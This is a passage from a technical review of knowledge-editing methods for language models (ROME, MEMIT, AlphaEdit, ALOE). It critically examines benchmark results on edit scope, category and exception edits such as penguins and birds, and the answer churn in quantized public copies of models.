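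Part of the problem is unavoidable because of the key's position. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Darrieux" depends only on the words up to that point. It is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next, so the update is the same too. Later layers have to combine the "not" with what the edited vector supplies.

However, the same could be true of facts the model learned in ordinary training, if it also retrieves them at the subject's name. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model completes "is not" with "French", which would be the natural comparison. If unedited Llama did this on 70 percent of the Multi-CounterFact prompts, the edited facts would be behaving like any others, and the errors would come from how the model handles negation. If the figure were 10 percent, the edits would be responsible for most of the errors.

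The last column is harder to explain by negation alone. Before the edit, the model already treated Darrieux's mother tongue as something other than English, so the negative edit added no new fact. It could only make the word "English" more likely, and it did so enough that the model then gave English as her mother tongue. A shortcut from subject to answer would have this effect. The result shows that the method can create such a shortcut, but not that ordinary positive edits consist only of shortcuts.

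### True or false

In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. After MEMIT edits on Multi-CounterFact, Llama gave the new answer to 98.2 percent of the original requests but labelled only 64.6 percent of the matching statements true. Qwen's scores were 93.4 and 37.3 percent. For Llama, the nine methods scored between 16 and 34 percent on the true-or-false test with MQuAKE, and between 46 and 77 percent with Multi-CounterFact.

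The scoring makes the edits look slightly worse than they are. Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, but counted those that it judged true before and false afterwards as failures. For example, a model might judge 20 of 100 statements true and 80 false before the edits. If the edits changed half of the 80 to true and 15 of the 20 stayed true, those 15 would be left out and the score would be 40 out of 85, or 47 percent, although the edits succeeded on 50 percent of the statements that needed to change.

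The bias is too small to explain the gap. A larger uncertainty is that we don't know how often the unedited models would label their own old facts as true in this format. If Qwen labelled as true only 60 percent of the facts it can complete, a result of 37 percent would be a much smaller failure. The two tests show that a high reliability score doesn't mean the model can use the new fact in other forms, but they are weaker evidence about why.

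### Edits that reach too few or too many cases

An edit can work on the original request and still have the wrong scope. Li and colleagues measured this with the editor M-ORE on LLaVA-v1.5, a model that answers questions about images. They kept only edits with perfect reliability, then required generality of at least 0.8 and locality of at least 0.95, using the lower of the text and image scores for each measure.

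| Result | Share of reliable edits |
|---|---|
| Right scope | 62.2% |
| Reached too few cases | 28.6% |
| Reached too many cases | 7.2% |
| Missed some cases and changed unrelated ones | 2.0% |

These edits were about four times as likely to be too narrow as too broad, but the ratio depends on the thresholds. The locality threshold is quite loose. If an edit leaves the model's output unchanged on 19 of 20 unrelated inputs and completely changes it on the last, with a KL divergence of 5, its locality is just above 0.95 and it passes.

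Unrelated inputs are also the easiest to leave unchanged. Facts about the same subject are much closer to the edit. If an edit changes a player's team, facts that depend on the team should change too, but his nationality should not. His nationality is roughly like the penguin for the rule "birds fly", a case that seems to be covered but isn't.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured how five editing methods affected neighbouring facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5 percent of the neighbouring facts that should have changed. They also turned 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. The methods were about as likely to change a neighbouring fact when they shouldn't as when they should,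 so the first figure alone would overstate their success.

The damage was greater when the keys of the facts to be preserved were close to the edited fact's key or to one another. Huang and colleagues treat these patterns as correlations because they didn't vary the positions of the keys.

### A proposed limit on the number of edits

Some of this damage may be unavoidable. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that an edit can't have both perfect generality and perfect locality if the model stores more features than a layer has dimensions, because the features' keys then have to overlap. Many researchers think language models do store features this way, which they call superposition.

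The toy keys from earlier show why. The key (1, 0) is 0.83 times the sum of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Because ΔW is linear, an update that leaves the outputs for those two keys unchanged can't change the output for (1, 0), as the edit requires. The same holds in a wide layer whenever the edited key is a weighted sum of keys whose outputs should stay the same.

This part of the argument is sound for a linear update. Guo goes further and puts a number on the damage. In a layer with d dimensions and α features per dimension, one edit changes the output for a randomly chosen other feature by at least

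(c/√d) × (size of the correction) × (1 − 1/α)

on average, where c describes how strongly the keys overlap. For Llama-2-7B, Guo uses d = 4,096, α = 2.1, c = 1.10 and an average correction of 0.87, which gives about 0.008 per edit. With a tolerance of 0.1, the model can take about 13 edits. Guo advises retraining after that.

The number 13 is much less well supported than the impossibility itself. It assumes that the changes from separate edits all point the same way and so add up in full, but changes in different directions partly cancel. In Guo's own proof, the variance grows in proportion to the number of edits, so the typical change grows with the square root of that number. By that formula, the typical change would reach 0.1 only after about 85 edits.

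The tolerance is also adjustable. Guo chose 0.1 because larger changes noticeably reduced the model's recall of other facts. Values from 0.05 to 0.15 give limits between 6 and 19 edits, so the agreement between theory and experiment on Llama-2-7B is less impressive than it looks. Checking whether the limit grows with the square root of the layer's width is a better test. Guo reports that it does, with limits of about 5 edits for GPT-2 Small and 13 for Llama-2-7B.

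The results for MEMIT fit less well. Guo's table shows how many of 5,000 trivia facts Llama-2-7B still got right after a series of edits.

| Number of edits | Facts kept after ROME | Facts kept after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

With ROME, retention fell below 90 percent after about 11 edits, close to the predicted 13. With MEMIT, which edited three layers, it fell below 90 percent after about 16 edits, although the theory predicts a limit of 38 for three layers.

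Li, Xu and Xu (2026) give a stronger counterexample in *ALOE*. They used AlphaEdit to make 1,266 edits from the KnowEdit benchmark to Llama-2-7B, almost 100 times Guo's limit for rank-one edits to one layer. The model gave the new answer to 96.9 percent of the original requests and 80.1 percent of the rewordings, and its locality score was 100 percent to three decimal places. Guo's limit is higher for edits that use more layers or a higher rank, but the claim that no engineering trick can keep both properties still looks too strong.

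The score of 100 percent doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. The edits could have shifted every output slightly without changing any answers in the test, because most answers have a large enough margin that a small shift doesn't change them. AlphaEdit did worse on another benchmark, CounterFact, where the same model gave the new answer to only 12.9 percent of rewordings and locality was 83.8 percent.

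Limiting an average over randomly chosen features does not reliably protect edge cases. A fact about the same person can have a key much closer to the edited fact's key than a random fact does. An edit could therefore stay well within Guo's tolerance on average and still overwrite the person's nationality.

### Training an edit where to stop

If the objective doesn't specify which inputs an edit should leave unaffected, one remedy is to include cases just outside the edit's scope, as the ALOE method does. For each edit, ALOE adds two trained vectors to one layer. The first is an address, which determines which inputs the edit applies to, and the second carries the new fact.

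When the layer receives a vector h, it measures how well the direction of h matches each address. If the match is too weak, the gate for that edit stays at exactly zero, so the edit does nothing. If the match is strong, the gate opens and the layer adds the second vector to its output. The gate isn't linear, so the argument about weighted sums of keys doesn't apply to it.

To learn the addresses, Li and colleagues train on rewordings of each request and on questions about the same subject whose answers should not change. For example, they pair an edit to a person's birthplace with a question about that person's employer. Machine learning researchers call these questions hard negatives because they are easy to mistake for questions the edit should affect.

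The training made nearby questions much easier to tell apart. In one test, the system had to match a reworded request to the right edit rather than to any of 16 other questions about the same subject. It was right 85.8 percent of the time using the learned addresses, compared with 31.2 percent using the model's raw internal vectors.

In the finished models, however, the edits were mostly too narrow. Across three models and three benchmarks, models edited with ALOE gave the new answer to at least 95.5 percent of the original requests but to only 22 to 47 percent of rewordings. Locality was at least 98.1 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for original requests and only 0.057 for rewordings. AlphaEdit's edits were too broad on Llama-3.1-8B with CounterFact, where the edited model gave the new answer to 81.3 percent of rewordings but had a locality of only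 32.5 percent.

Huang and colleagues take a different approach and plan the edit together with its neighbours. Their method, joint neighbourhood optimization, works in four steps:

1. List the facts that should change with the edit and nearby facts that should not.
2. Choose output vectors for the edited fact and all the facts that should change with it at the same time. The objective rewards correct new answers. It penalizes large changes, especially where a key lies close to one that should be preserved, and it keeps the outputs similar for facts with similar keys.
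3. Check whether the planned vectors would produce the right answers. If the main fact fails, or more than one of its neighbours does, cancel the edit.
4. Apply the remaining edits with an update like AlphaEdit's.

On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the method scored 58 to 73 percent on three measures of updating related facts, compared with 49 to 69 percent for the best rival on each measure. On two measures of preserving facts, it scored 72 and 64 percent, compared with 59 and 50. Its reliability was 96.2 percent, lower than the best rival's 99.2 percent, mainly because it cancelled 3.7 percent of the edits. Without the check that cancels edits, its reliability was 98.9 percent and both preservation scores were still well above the rivals'.

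The two penalties had fairly separate effects. Removing the penalty that limits changes near preserved keys lowered the preservation scores by 16 and 19 points but the updating scores by less than 2. Removing the penalty that coordinates related facts lowered the updating scores by about 11 points. An editor can therefore improve both preservation and updating at once, but it needs a good list of neighbours. Huang and colleagues generated the lists automatically, checked a sample, and found about 90 percent of it fully valid.

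### Benchmarks that never require restraint

Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged and store new facts in a separate memory. For each question, they must determine whether a stored edit applies. Singh (2026) found in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* that common benchmarks can't test this step.

Singh built an editor that could recite the stored fact, reason from retrieved evidence, or ignore the edit and answer from the model's own knowledge. Singh tested every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets. Choosing the best action for each question gave 78.74 percent accuracy, and a fixed rule that never ignored the edit gave the same accuracy. Ignoring the edit produced a correct answer on only 19 questions, and another action also produced a correct answer on all 19.

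This is because these questions all ask about a fact that an edit has changed, so the old answer is always wrong and an editor that applied its edits far too widely would not be penalised. Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for half of the questions. Choosing well between actions then improved the score by 4.2 percentage points, and ignoring the stored edits was the only right action on 52 questions.

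The criticism doesn't cover every test. CounterFact has a separate set of questions about neighbouring facts, and Singh reports scores on it. RippleEdits, the benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, includes questions about the same subject whose answers the edit should not change. Singh's own editor preserved only 5 percent of these answers in GPT-J by Singh's measure, compared with 17 percent for the unedited model.

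On the same benchmark, putting the new fact into the prompt instead of editing the weights gave the best combined score for updating and preserving facts, at 39.6 percent in GPT-J, compared with 14.1 percent for AlphaEdit and 13.1 percent for ROME. The model applied a fact more appropriately when it was in the prompt than when an editor had written it into the weights.

### Whether edits survive later training

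None of these experiments fine-tuned a model after correcting its facts, as developers may want to do. The nearest evidence is about how later edits affect earlier ones. In Guo's experiment, the share of edits that worked fell from 98.6 percent after one ROME edit to 76.2 percent after 50, and from 97.9 to 84.1 percent with MEMIT. The difference between the two methods was larger in Singh's experiment, where ROME's scores for retention and locality both fell to zero by the 25th edit in GPT-2 XL, while MEMIT's were 100 percent at every recorded checkpoint in GPT-J.

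Fine-tuning could undo an edit by changing the edited matrix directly, or by changing earlier layers so that the subject's name no longer produces the same key. In the second case, the new key would usually receive only part of the correction. As with a scaled-down adapter, the edits most at risk are those that only just made the new answer more likely than the old one.

A narrow gate could fail more suddenly. ALOE's gates mostly stay closed when a request is reworded, so a modest shift in the model's internal vectors might close them too. If so, the edits with the best locality would be the least durable. The type of fine-tuning should also matter, because a developer can recover an edit lost after LoRA by removing the adapter, whereas full fine-tuning can overwrite the edit permanently.

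To test this, researchers could pair each edited fact with an ordinary fact that has the same margin, fine-tune the model on unrelated text, and compare how many of each the model retains. They should also score neighbouring facts separately, since locality could improve only because the edit is fading.

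## Experiments that change what belongs to a category

Suppose a model wrongly classifies penguins as fish, and a developer corrects it with the edit "A penguin is a bird". The model should now output that penguins have feathers instead of scales. It should still output that they swim and that they hatch from eggs, as both birds and fish usually do. It should not output that they fly, although most birds do.

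Changing what counts as a bird is a harder test of a concept than changing someone's mother tongue, because the edit doesn't mention feathers, eggs or flight. The model has to work out the consequences from what it already represents about birds and penguins. A new member of a category also shouldn't take on everything that is true of most members. Kirkpatrick and Sterken point out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false as a generic, even though most Canadians are right-handed. A model that learns that someone is Canadian therefore shouldn't change its answer about which hand she writes with.

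### Turning a Siamese cat into a dog

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) is a benchmark of 976 edits that each move an item to a new category. It covers 41 categories, such as dogs and trumpets, each with four members and a list of properties. An item can move only within a broad group, so a Siamese cat can become a dog but not a trumpet.

The edit gives only the new category, "A Siamese is a kind of dog". The model then has to complete "A sound a Siamese makes is" with "bark", "chirp", "meow" or "moo". This answer should change to "bark", because barking is listed as a property of dogs but not of cats. The edit shouldn't change the answer about having fur, which is listed for both.

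Powell and colleagues edited a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, with fine-tuning and with ROME, the rank-one method for editing facts. They also tested the unedited model with a prompt that began "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
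| Properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| – common members | 13% | 22% | 40% | 47% | 86% |
| – rare members | 15% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 87% |

The unedited model already scored 78 percent on the properties that should stay the same, so those scores are weak evidence of what the weight edits did. On the properties that should change, fine-tuning did no better than guessing. The unedited model did worse than guessing, probably because the old property was always among the options. An edit that only made the model forget what cats are like would therefore raise its score on these properties.

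The human figures come from 19 people who answered 100 questions each. Their instructions, which used the example of a parrot becoming a fish, were to let each item take on the properties of its new category. The edited models had no such instruction, so the gap may partly reflect how clearly people understood the task.

ROME's edits also mostly failed when the question was reversed. When the model was asked for a type of dog and had to answer "Siamese", ROME's success rate fell from 78 to 10 percent. ROME changes what the model retrieves at the item's name, and in the reversed question that name appears only among the answers.

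Powell and colleagues conclude that atypical members of a category are easier to edit. They use "atypical" to mean rare, such as a Pekingese compared with a Labrador. The advantage is small, and it shrinks further after subtracting the unedited model's scores. After that subtraction, ROME gained 30 points on rare members and 27 on common ones, while the prompt gained 33 and 34, respectively.

A rare member of a category is also not necessarily an exception to it. The benchmark's four birds are the sparrow, canary, woodpecker and partridge, all of which fly. The benchmark gives every member all of its category's properties, so if it included penguins, it would count flying as correct for them. Its list for snakes includes hatching from an egg, yet two of the four snakes, the copperhead and the Gaboon viper, bear live young. So when an edit reclassifies the copperhead as a bird, the benchmark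 counts hatching from an egg as a property it keeps, although copperheads don't hatch from eggs.

### Definitions that change without their members

In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced ConceptEdit, a benchmark of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. For example, an edit could give "publisher" the definition of "skyscraper", a very tall building. The researchers then test whether the edited model still places instances such as Victoria University Press in the category "publisher". Their instance-change score is the net share of instances that leave the category.

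The table shows results for edits that took the new definition from a related concept. Definitions from unrelated concepts gave similar scores.

| Method | Llama-2: new definition | Llama-2: instance change | Mistral: new definition | Mistral: instance change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% | 100% | 0% |
| ROME | 92.5% | 32.7% | 96.5% | 10.6% |
| MEMIT | 91.2% | 30.8% | 95.2% | 16.8% |
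| Definition in the prompt | 89.2% | 3.8% | 90.2% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning changed definitions more effectively than the other methods but was the least effective at changing category membership. When the fine-tuned Llama model generated definitions freely, GPT-4 rated 366 of them as closer to the new definition than to the old one. However, the model rarely applied the new definitions when deciding what belonged to a category.

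It isn't always clear that the model should apply the new definition. Someone who has just read that a publisher is a very tall building, when asked whether Victoria University Press is a publisher, might still take the word in its ordinary sense and answer yes. The score also measures only what happens to old members of the category. The benchmark doesn't check whether the Empire State Building becomes a publisher, as it should under the new definition.

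Wang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of knowledge depend on different parts of the network. They traced which internal vectors affected the model's answers about publishers. For questions about membership, attention in the first ten layers mattered most, whereas ROME and MEMIT change the MLP layers. They looked closely at only a few concepts, so this explanation is tentative.

Concept edits also seem to degrade faster than fact edits as a developer makes more of them. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make up to 200 ConceptEdit changes to Llama-2 in sequence and tested the model after the last one. They repeated this with PRUNE, their method for limiting the damage.

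| Edits | ROME: new definition | ROME: unrelated answers kept | With PRUNE: new definition | With PRUNE: unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 36% | 76% | 72% |
| 50 | 55% | 20% | 57% | 73% |
| 100 | 28% | 6% | 46% | 64% |
| 200 | 10% | 5% | 36% | 47% |

Ma and colleagues report that performance was still relatively high after 100 fact edits. They attribute the difference between fact edits and concept edits to concepts being more abstract. But a definition is also much longer than a single name, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of abstractness. It also covers only one model and one editing method.

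PRUNE shrinks the largest singular values of the combined update, which grow quickly as edits accumulate. After 200 fact edits with ROME, the largest was about eight times what it had been after 10.

### Why broad categories might resist editing

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested whether implausible edits are harder to make. They measured an edit's implausibility by how little probability the model gave the new answer before the edit, and its failure by how little probability the model gave that answer afterwards. Their dataset has 99 chains, such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain supplies a narrow edit ("A British Shorthair is a kind of dog") and a broad one ("A cat is a kind of plant").

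The broad edits were less plausible on average under all three models tested. Less plausible edits also tended to fail more, and this correlation was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and method.

A low starting probability could be enough to explain this. If an edit raises the new answer's logit by 8 and leaves the others alone, an answer that started at 1 percent ends at 97 percent, while one that started at 0.01 percent ends at 23 percent.

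Another explanation from Ge and colleagues is that a broad edit implies many narrower ones. If cats are plants, so are British Shorthairs and every other breed. This would make it harder for a model to become consistent, but it doesn't directly explain their results. They measured only the probability of "plant" after "A cat is a kind of", so a model could score perfectly without changing its answers about any breed.

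The evidence that broad edits fail more is also weaker than the paper suggests. Broad edits were significantly less effective in only 3 of the 12 combinations, all with ROME or MEMIT on GPT-2 models. Ge and colleagues tested only whether broad edits were less effective, not whether narrow ones were. In five other combinations their p-values are above 0.95, so the opposite test would have found narrow edits significantly less effective. Four of these five are the fine-tuning and LoRA results on the two GPT-2 models. Wang and colleagues also found only a slightly higher success rate for the narrowest concepts.

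*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger support to the idea that breadth matters. The researchers used AlphaEdit to edit 13 models, with 1 to 123 billion weights, at three levels from broad topics down to specific items. Edits to specific items could reach nearly perfect accuracy with few examples, while edits to broad topics levelled off at a lower accuracy. Some of their questions are about an edit's consequences, so the number of implied changes could explain the difference here.

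Edits also changed related facts that should have stayed the same. The paper's introduction reports that this was worst at the higher levels, but its results section reports that it was worst at the lower ones.

### Membership or similarity

How far an edit to "bird" reaches should depend on how a model passes properties from a category to its members. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) studied this in four unedited chat models. It used invented properties so that the models couldn't rely on facts from training. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?"

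The right answer is yes for members of the category and no for everything else. Between 79 and 90 percent of answers were right, depending on the model and the set of questions. But the probability of "yes" also rose with an item's similarity to the category. The rank correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 for a similarity measure derived from human judgements. By that measure, a bee (0.92) is more similar to the category "bird" than a penguin is (0.82).

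Membership mattered more than similarity on average. The models generally favoured "yes" even for members with low similarity, and only Llama 3 favoured it for similar non-members.

Inside the models, category membership and similarity were harder to separate. The researchers looked for directions in the internal vectors that carried the answer to "Is B a kind of A?". They tested these directions by copying their values from one prompt into another and checking whether the answer changed as it should. This worked 80 to 85 percent of the time on a balanced set of questions. On a harder set, which contained only dissimilar members and similar non-members, it worked 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

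Membership and similarity predict different results for an edit that makes birds daxable. If only membership counts, penguins should become daxable as readily as robins, and bees shouldn't change. If only similarity counts, robins should change most, and bees should change more than penguins. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't test any edits, but the results for unedited models suggest a mixture, in which penguins would change less reliably than robins and some of the effect would spread to bees.

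Membership alone would imply that penguins fly, and similarity would only make the model less certain that they do. To answer correctly, the model also has to apply what it has learned about penguins in particular. An invented property has no learned exceptions like this.

### Tests of rules since 2025

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no editing test that scores typical members and true exceptions separately. *CaseEdit* (2025) comes closest in wording, with typical and atypical contexts for household objects, but its atypical cases are unusual places or uses for an object, not unusual members of a category.

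Two benchmarks test knowledge editing with rules. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) builds a network of facts related to the edits, extracts logical rules from it, and turns them into questions about what should follow from the edits. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 rules from mathematics and physics, and tests whether a rule's formula, description and instances still agree after an edit. It finds formulas and descriptions mainly in earlier layers and instances more in middle layers, and gets better results by updating the two sets of layers separately. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a new definition often does not affect the instances.

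*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) is mainly about exceptions. The method writes a decision rule into a small network and reserves some of the network's units for each company or product that needs an exception. An exception then can't affect decisions about any other company or product, and a developer can remove it exactly. But this works because each company or product has its own input, which a language model's internal vectors don't provide. O'Hare also concedes that a plain table of exceptions next to the rule would make the same decisions.

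### A test with robins and penguins

A direct test could use a bee, which flies, and a trout, which doesn't. Separate edits would reclassify each animal as a kind of robin and as a kind of penguin. All four edits make the animal a bird, but the edited model should treat it as able to fly only when it is classed as a robin.

| Edit | Right answer | If the edit has no effect on flight | If the model applies "birds fly" to every bird |
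|---|---|---|---|
| Trout becomes a robin | flies | does not fly | flies |
| Trout becomes a penguin | does not fly | does not fly | flies |
| Bee becomes a robin | flies | flies | flies |
| Bee becomes a penguin | does not fly | flies | flies |

A model that ignores the edit gets two of the four right, and so does one that applies the general rule without exceptions. Only a model that applies both the rule and its exception gets all four right. The researchers should also ask about feathers, which the edit should give to all four animals, and about hatching from eggs, which it shouldn't change.

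A second set of edits would change the category by making all birds except penguins daxable. The edited model should then classify robins and ostriches as daxable, but not emperor penguins. If it classifies ostriches as not daxable, it has probably applied the new exception to flightless birds in general. The experiments should also check that the model still treats penguins as an exception to the rule that birds can fly.

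Before any edit, the model should answer correctly about flight in robins, penguins, trout and bees. The researchers should also test the model by stating each new classification in the prompt, without changing the weights. If the prompt says that trout are a kind of penguin and the model can't work out that they don't fly, the same failure after an edit can't be attributed to the edit.

Typical members and exceptions should be about equally common in text, so that the experiment doesn't confuse exceptions with rare words, as the earlier benchmark could. For testing typicality, pairs of items that differ widely in how typical they are are better, because in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), models were much better at picking the more typical item when people had named one far more readily than the other.

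A reliable score needs more than one rule with an exception, and others are easy to find, such as mammals and the platypus, or snakes and the copperhead. Researchers could make the same edits with a rank-one rewrite and with adapters of several ranks, and score the penguin and robin edits separately. If the penguin scores rose as the rank increased while the robin scores stayed level, that would be evidence that an exception needs a larger update than the rule it overrides.

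## What published results on released compressed models show

Most people who use a compressed model didn't compress it themselves. They rely on average scores from a leaderboard, the company that released it, or the paper that introduced the compression method. Some evaluators also publish which questions each model got right, so researchers can count the questions where the compressed model's result differs from the original's.

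### A survey of 1,707 comparisons

Singh's *Certifying Compressed Language Models* uses public item-level results to make 1,707 comparisons between a base model and a quantized copy. The models have 1.3 to 405 billion weights. Each comparison covers one task, often a single subject from a larger exam, and includes only items on which both models received an identical prompt.

Across comparisons, a median of 12.0 percent of items changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This churn was about five times the median net change in accuracy, which was 2.2 percentage points. When calculated within each comparison, the ratio of churn to net change was typically 3.9, excluding comparisons with no net change.

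Most of the comparisons use models from around 2023 that volunteers compressed and submitted to a public leaderboard. The rest use versions of Llama 3.1 that the software company Red Hat compressed and tested itself.

| | Volunteers' copies | Red Hat's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median churn | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net change in accuracy | 2.6 points | 0.9 points |
| Shown to be equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
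| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |

The newer copies changed about a third as many answers as the older ones. Better compression probably explains part of this, but the models and tasks also differ. In both groups, most comparisons had too few items to show either that the models were equivalent or that they differed.

Even the lower churn is compatible with severe losses on edge cases. If a copy has a churn of 4.8 percent and loses 0.9 points of accuracy, about 2.9 percent of the items went from right to wrong. If edge cases make up 2 percent of the test, those items could include all of them or none. The published results can't show which, because nobody has labelled the edge cases.

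### Identical scores with different answers

In 145 of the comparisons, the copy had exactly the same accuracy as its base model, but individual items had changed in 128 of them. The median churn across all 145 was 7.2 percent.

The most extreme case is a 4-bit copy of Baize-v2-7B, tested on 198 high-school geography questions. The copy and the base model each got 85 right, but the copy missed 34 questions that the base model got right and got 34 right that the base model missed, so about a third of the questions changed between right and wrong. Singh warns that this case isn't typical. It comes from the older group, and gains and losses are more likely to balance exactly on a small test. If each of the 68 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, they would balance exactly about 10 percent of the time.

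Much of this churn may come from guessing. The questions have four options, so a model that could reliably answer 47 of them and guessed at random on the other 151 would get about 85 right. If compression only replaced those guesses with new random ones, the model would lose about 28 right answers and gain about 28. The case shows that many answers can change while the score stays the same, but it is weak evidence that the copy lost the knowledge behind 34 answers.

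### What equivalence claims report

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. Seven come from papers on compression methods, six from model cards or company announcements, and three from software vendors' documentation.

None of them said in advance how large a difference would count as negligible. Ten made the claim only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result. None released item-level results for the tasks used to support its claim, so outsiders can't calculate the churn behind any of the claims. Three did release item-level results for other tasks.

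Singh judged the evidence offered for the claims and did not call any of them false. Of the 11 tests Singh could assess against a tolerance of 2 points, 10 had enough items to support a claim about average accuracy. No source reported its churn, so Singh estimated it from the survey. For two claims about pruning, the estimates came from quantized models, which are a poor match for pruned ones, but both tests were far larger than required.

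The exception was the paper that introduced GPTQ, which used 1,838 items, but Singh's central estimate required 2,010. Singh treats this case as unresolved because a lower estimate of churn reduces the requirement to 1,364. But both requirements come from the uncorrected sample-size formula. Correcting it to restore the intended 80 percent chance of passing raises the lower requirement to about 1,890, so the test was slightly too small on either estimate. The other 10 tests were still large enough after this correction.

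Four of the five remaining claims lacked necessary information, such as a score for the original model. The fifth, from the paper that introduced AWQ, was about the quality of image captions, which the test didn't mark as simply right or wrong.

Even the largest tests in the audit, with 42,701 items, would be too small to measure changes in accuracy on edge cases precisely enough. If 2 percent of the items were edge cases and a quarter of those changed between right and wrong, as in the earlier example, the 90 percent interval for the difference in accuracy on them would extend about 2.8 points on each side, more than the 2-point tolerance.

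### Rankings that depend on the calibration sample

The two copies of Qwen2.5-7B that differed on 17.7 percent of maths problems came from a larger experiment, in which Singh tested whether the calibration sample, the text that guides the rounding, affects which compression method looks better. Singh compressed four models to 4 bits with GPTQ and with AWQ, using the same five samples of web text for both methods. Differences in the text therefore can't explain why one method did better than the other on a given sample.

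The table shows the difference in accuracy between the two copies, in percentage points. A positive number means that GPTQ did better.

| Model and test | Average of five samples | Range | Winner changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | −1.2 | −2.9 to +1.2 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | −9.7 | −11.1 to −8.0 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | −3.1 | −9.1 to −0.9 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | +1.8 | −0.5 to +3.5 | yes |
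| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.2 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +0.6 | −2.3 to +2.2 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.7 | −4.7 to +1.8 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | −1.3 | −3.6 to +2.3 | yes |

Changing only the calibration sample reversed the ranking in five of the eight comparisons. A difference between one published GPTQ copy and one AWQ copy may therefore come more from their calibration samples than from the methods.

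The two reversals on MMLU are the stronger evidence, because that test had 14,042 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, about 18 percent of the answers differed in correctness between the two copies. If each of these differences had been a coin toss, the gap in accuracy would typically have been about 0.4 points. Instead, AWQ led by 4.7 points with one sample and GPTQ by 1.8 with another. The sample therefore affected how well the copies performed, and didn't just flip answers that were nearly tied. On GSM8K, with 1,000 maths problems, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.4 points, so it is less certain that the ranking would hold on other problems.

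Averaging over the five samples made the rankings more stable. In three of the five comparisons where the winner changed, the average ranking stayed the same in more than 95 percent of Singh's simulated repeats. The experiment didn't test whether adding known exceptions to the calibration text would help a compressed copy keep those exceptions.

### Choosing between public copies

Publishers often report a compressed copy's KL divergence from the base model, partly because measuring it takes little compute. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested how well this divergence predicts performance in 28 public copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2, a programming model. They recorded gains and losses on individual items in tests of programming, maths, tool use and following instructions.

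Across all the copies, higher KL divergence went with lower average scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Users are most likely to choose between the copies closest to the originals, and among those the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither of them significant. KL divergence still correlated with the number of items that changed (0.94 and 0.55), but it did not reliably predict whether the changes were gains or losses.

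The first result is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "closest" so that the correlation below it would not be significant. They repeated the analysis on copies that kept at least 99 percent of the original's average score, and the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. This avoids the circular choice, but selecting copies with similar scores weakens any correlation with the score. The researchers all work at ByteShape, and the copies they tested include one of the company's own.

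A user who wants to preserve a model's behaviour may still prefer the copy with the lower KL divergence, because it probably changes fewer answers. But these measurements mostly used encyclopedia text, where any given exception may be rare.

### Hosted versions of the same model

Many people use an open model through a hosting company, which may run it at a lower precision. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 hosted services for 14 open models. Some hosts declared a precision, from 16 bits down to 4, and others declared none. The researchers asked each service 96 questions, four times each, and compared its answers with those of other hosts of the same model. They released the transcripts, so others can check individual answers.

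*Ventor-QTest* (2026) lists causes other than compression for differences between hosts, including different software and ways of splitting text into tokens. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) adds that hosts may alter prompts, fine-tune the model or add safety filters. *Token Arena* (2026) labels a service "quantized or modified" if its output probabilities differ enough from those of a reference service, but software differences could also contribute to this gap.

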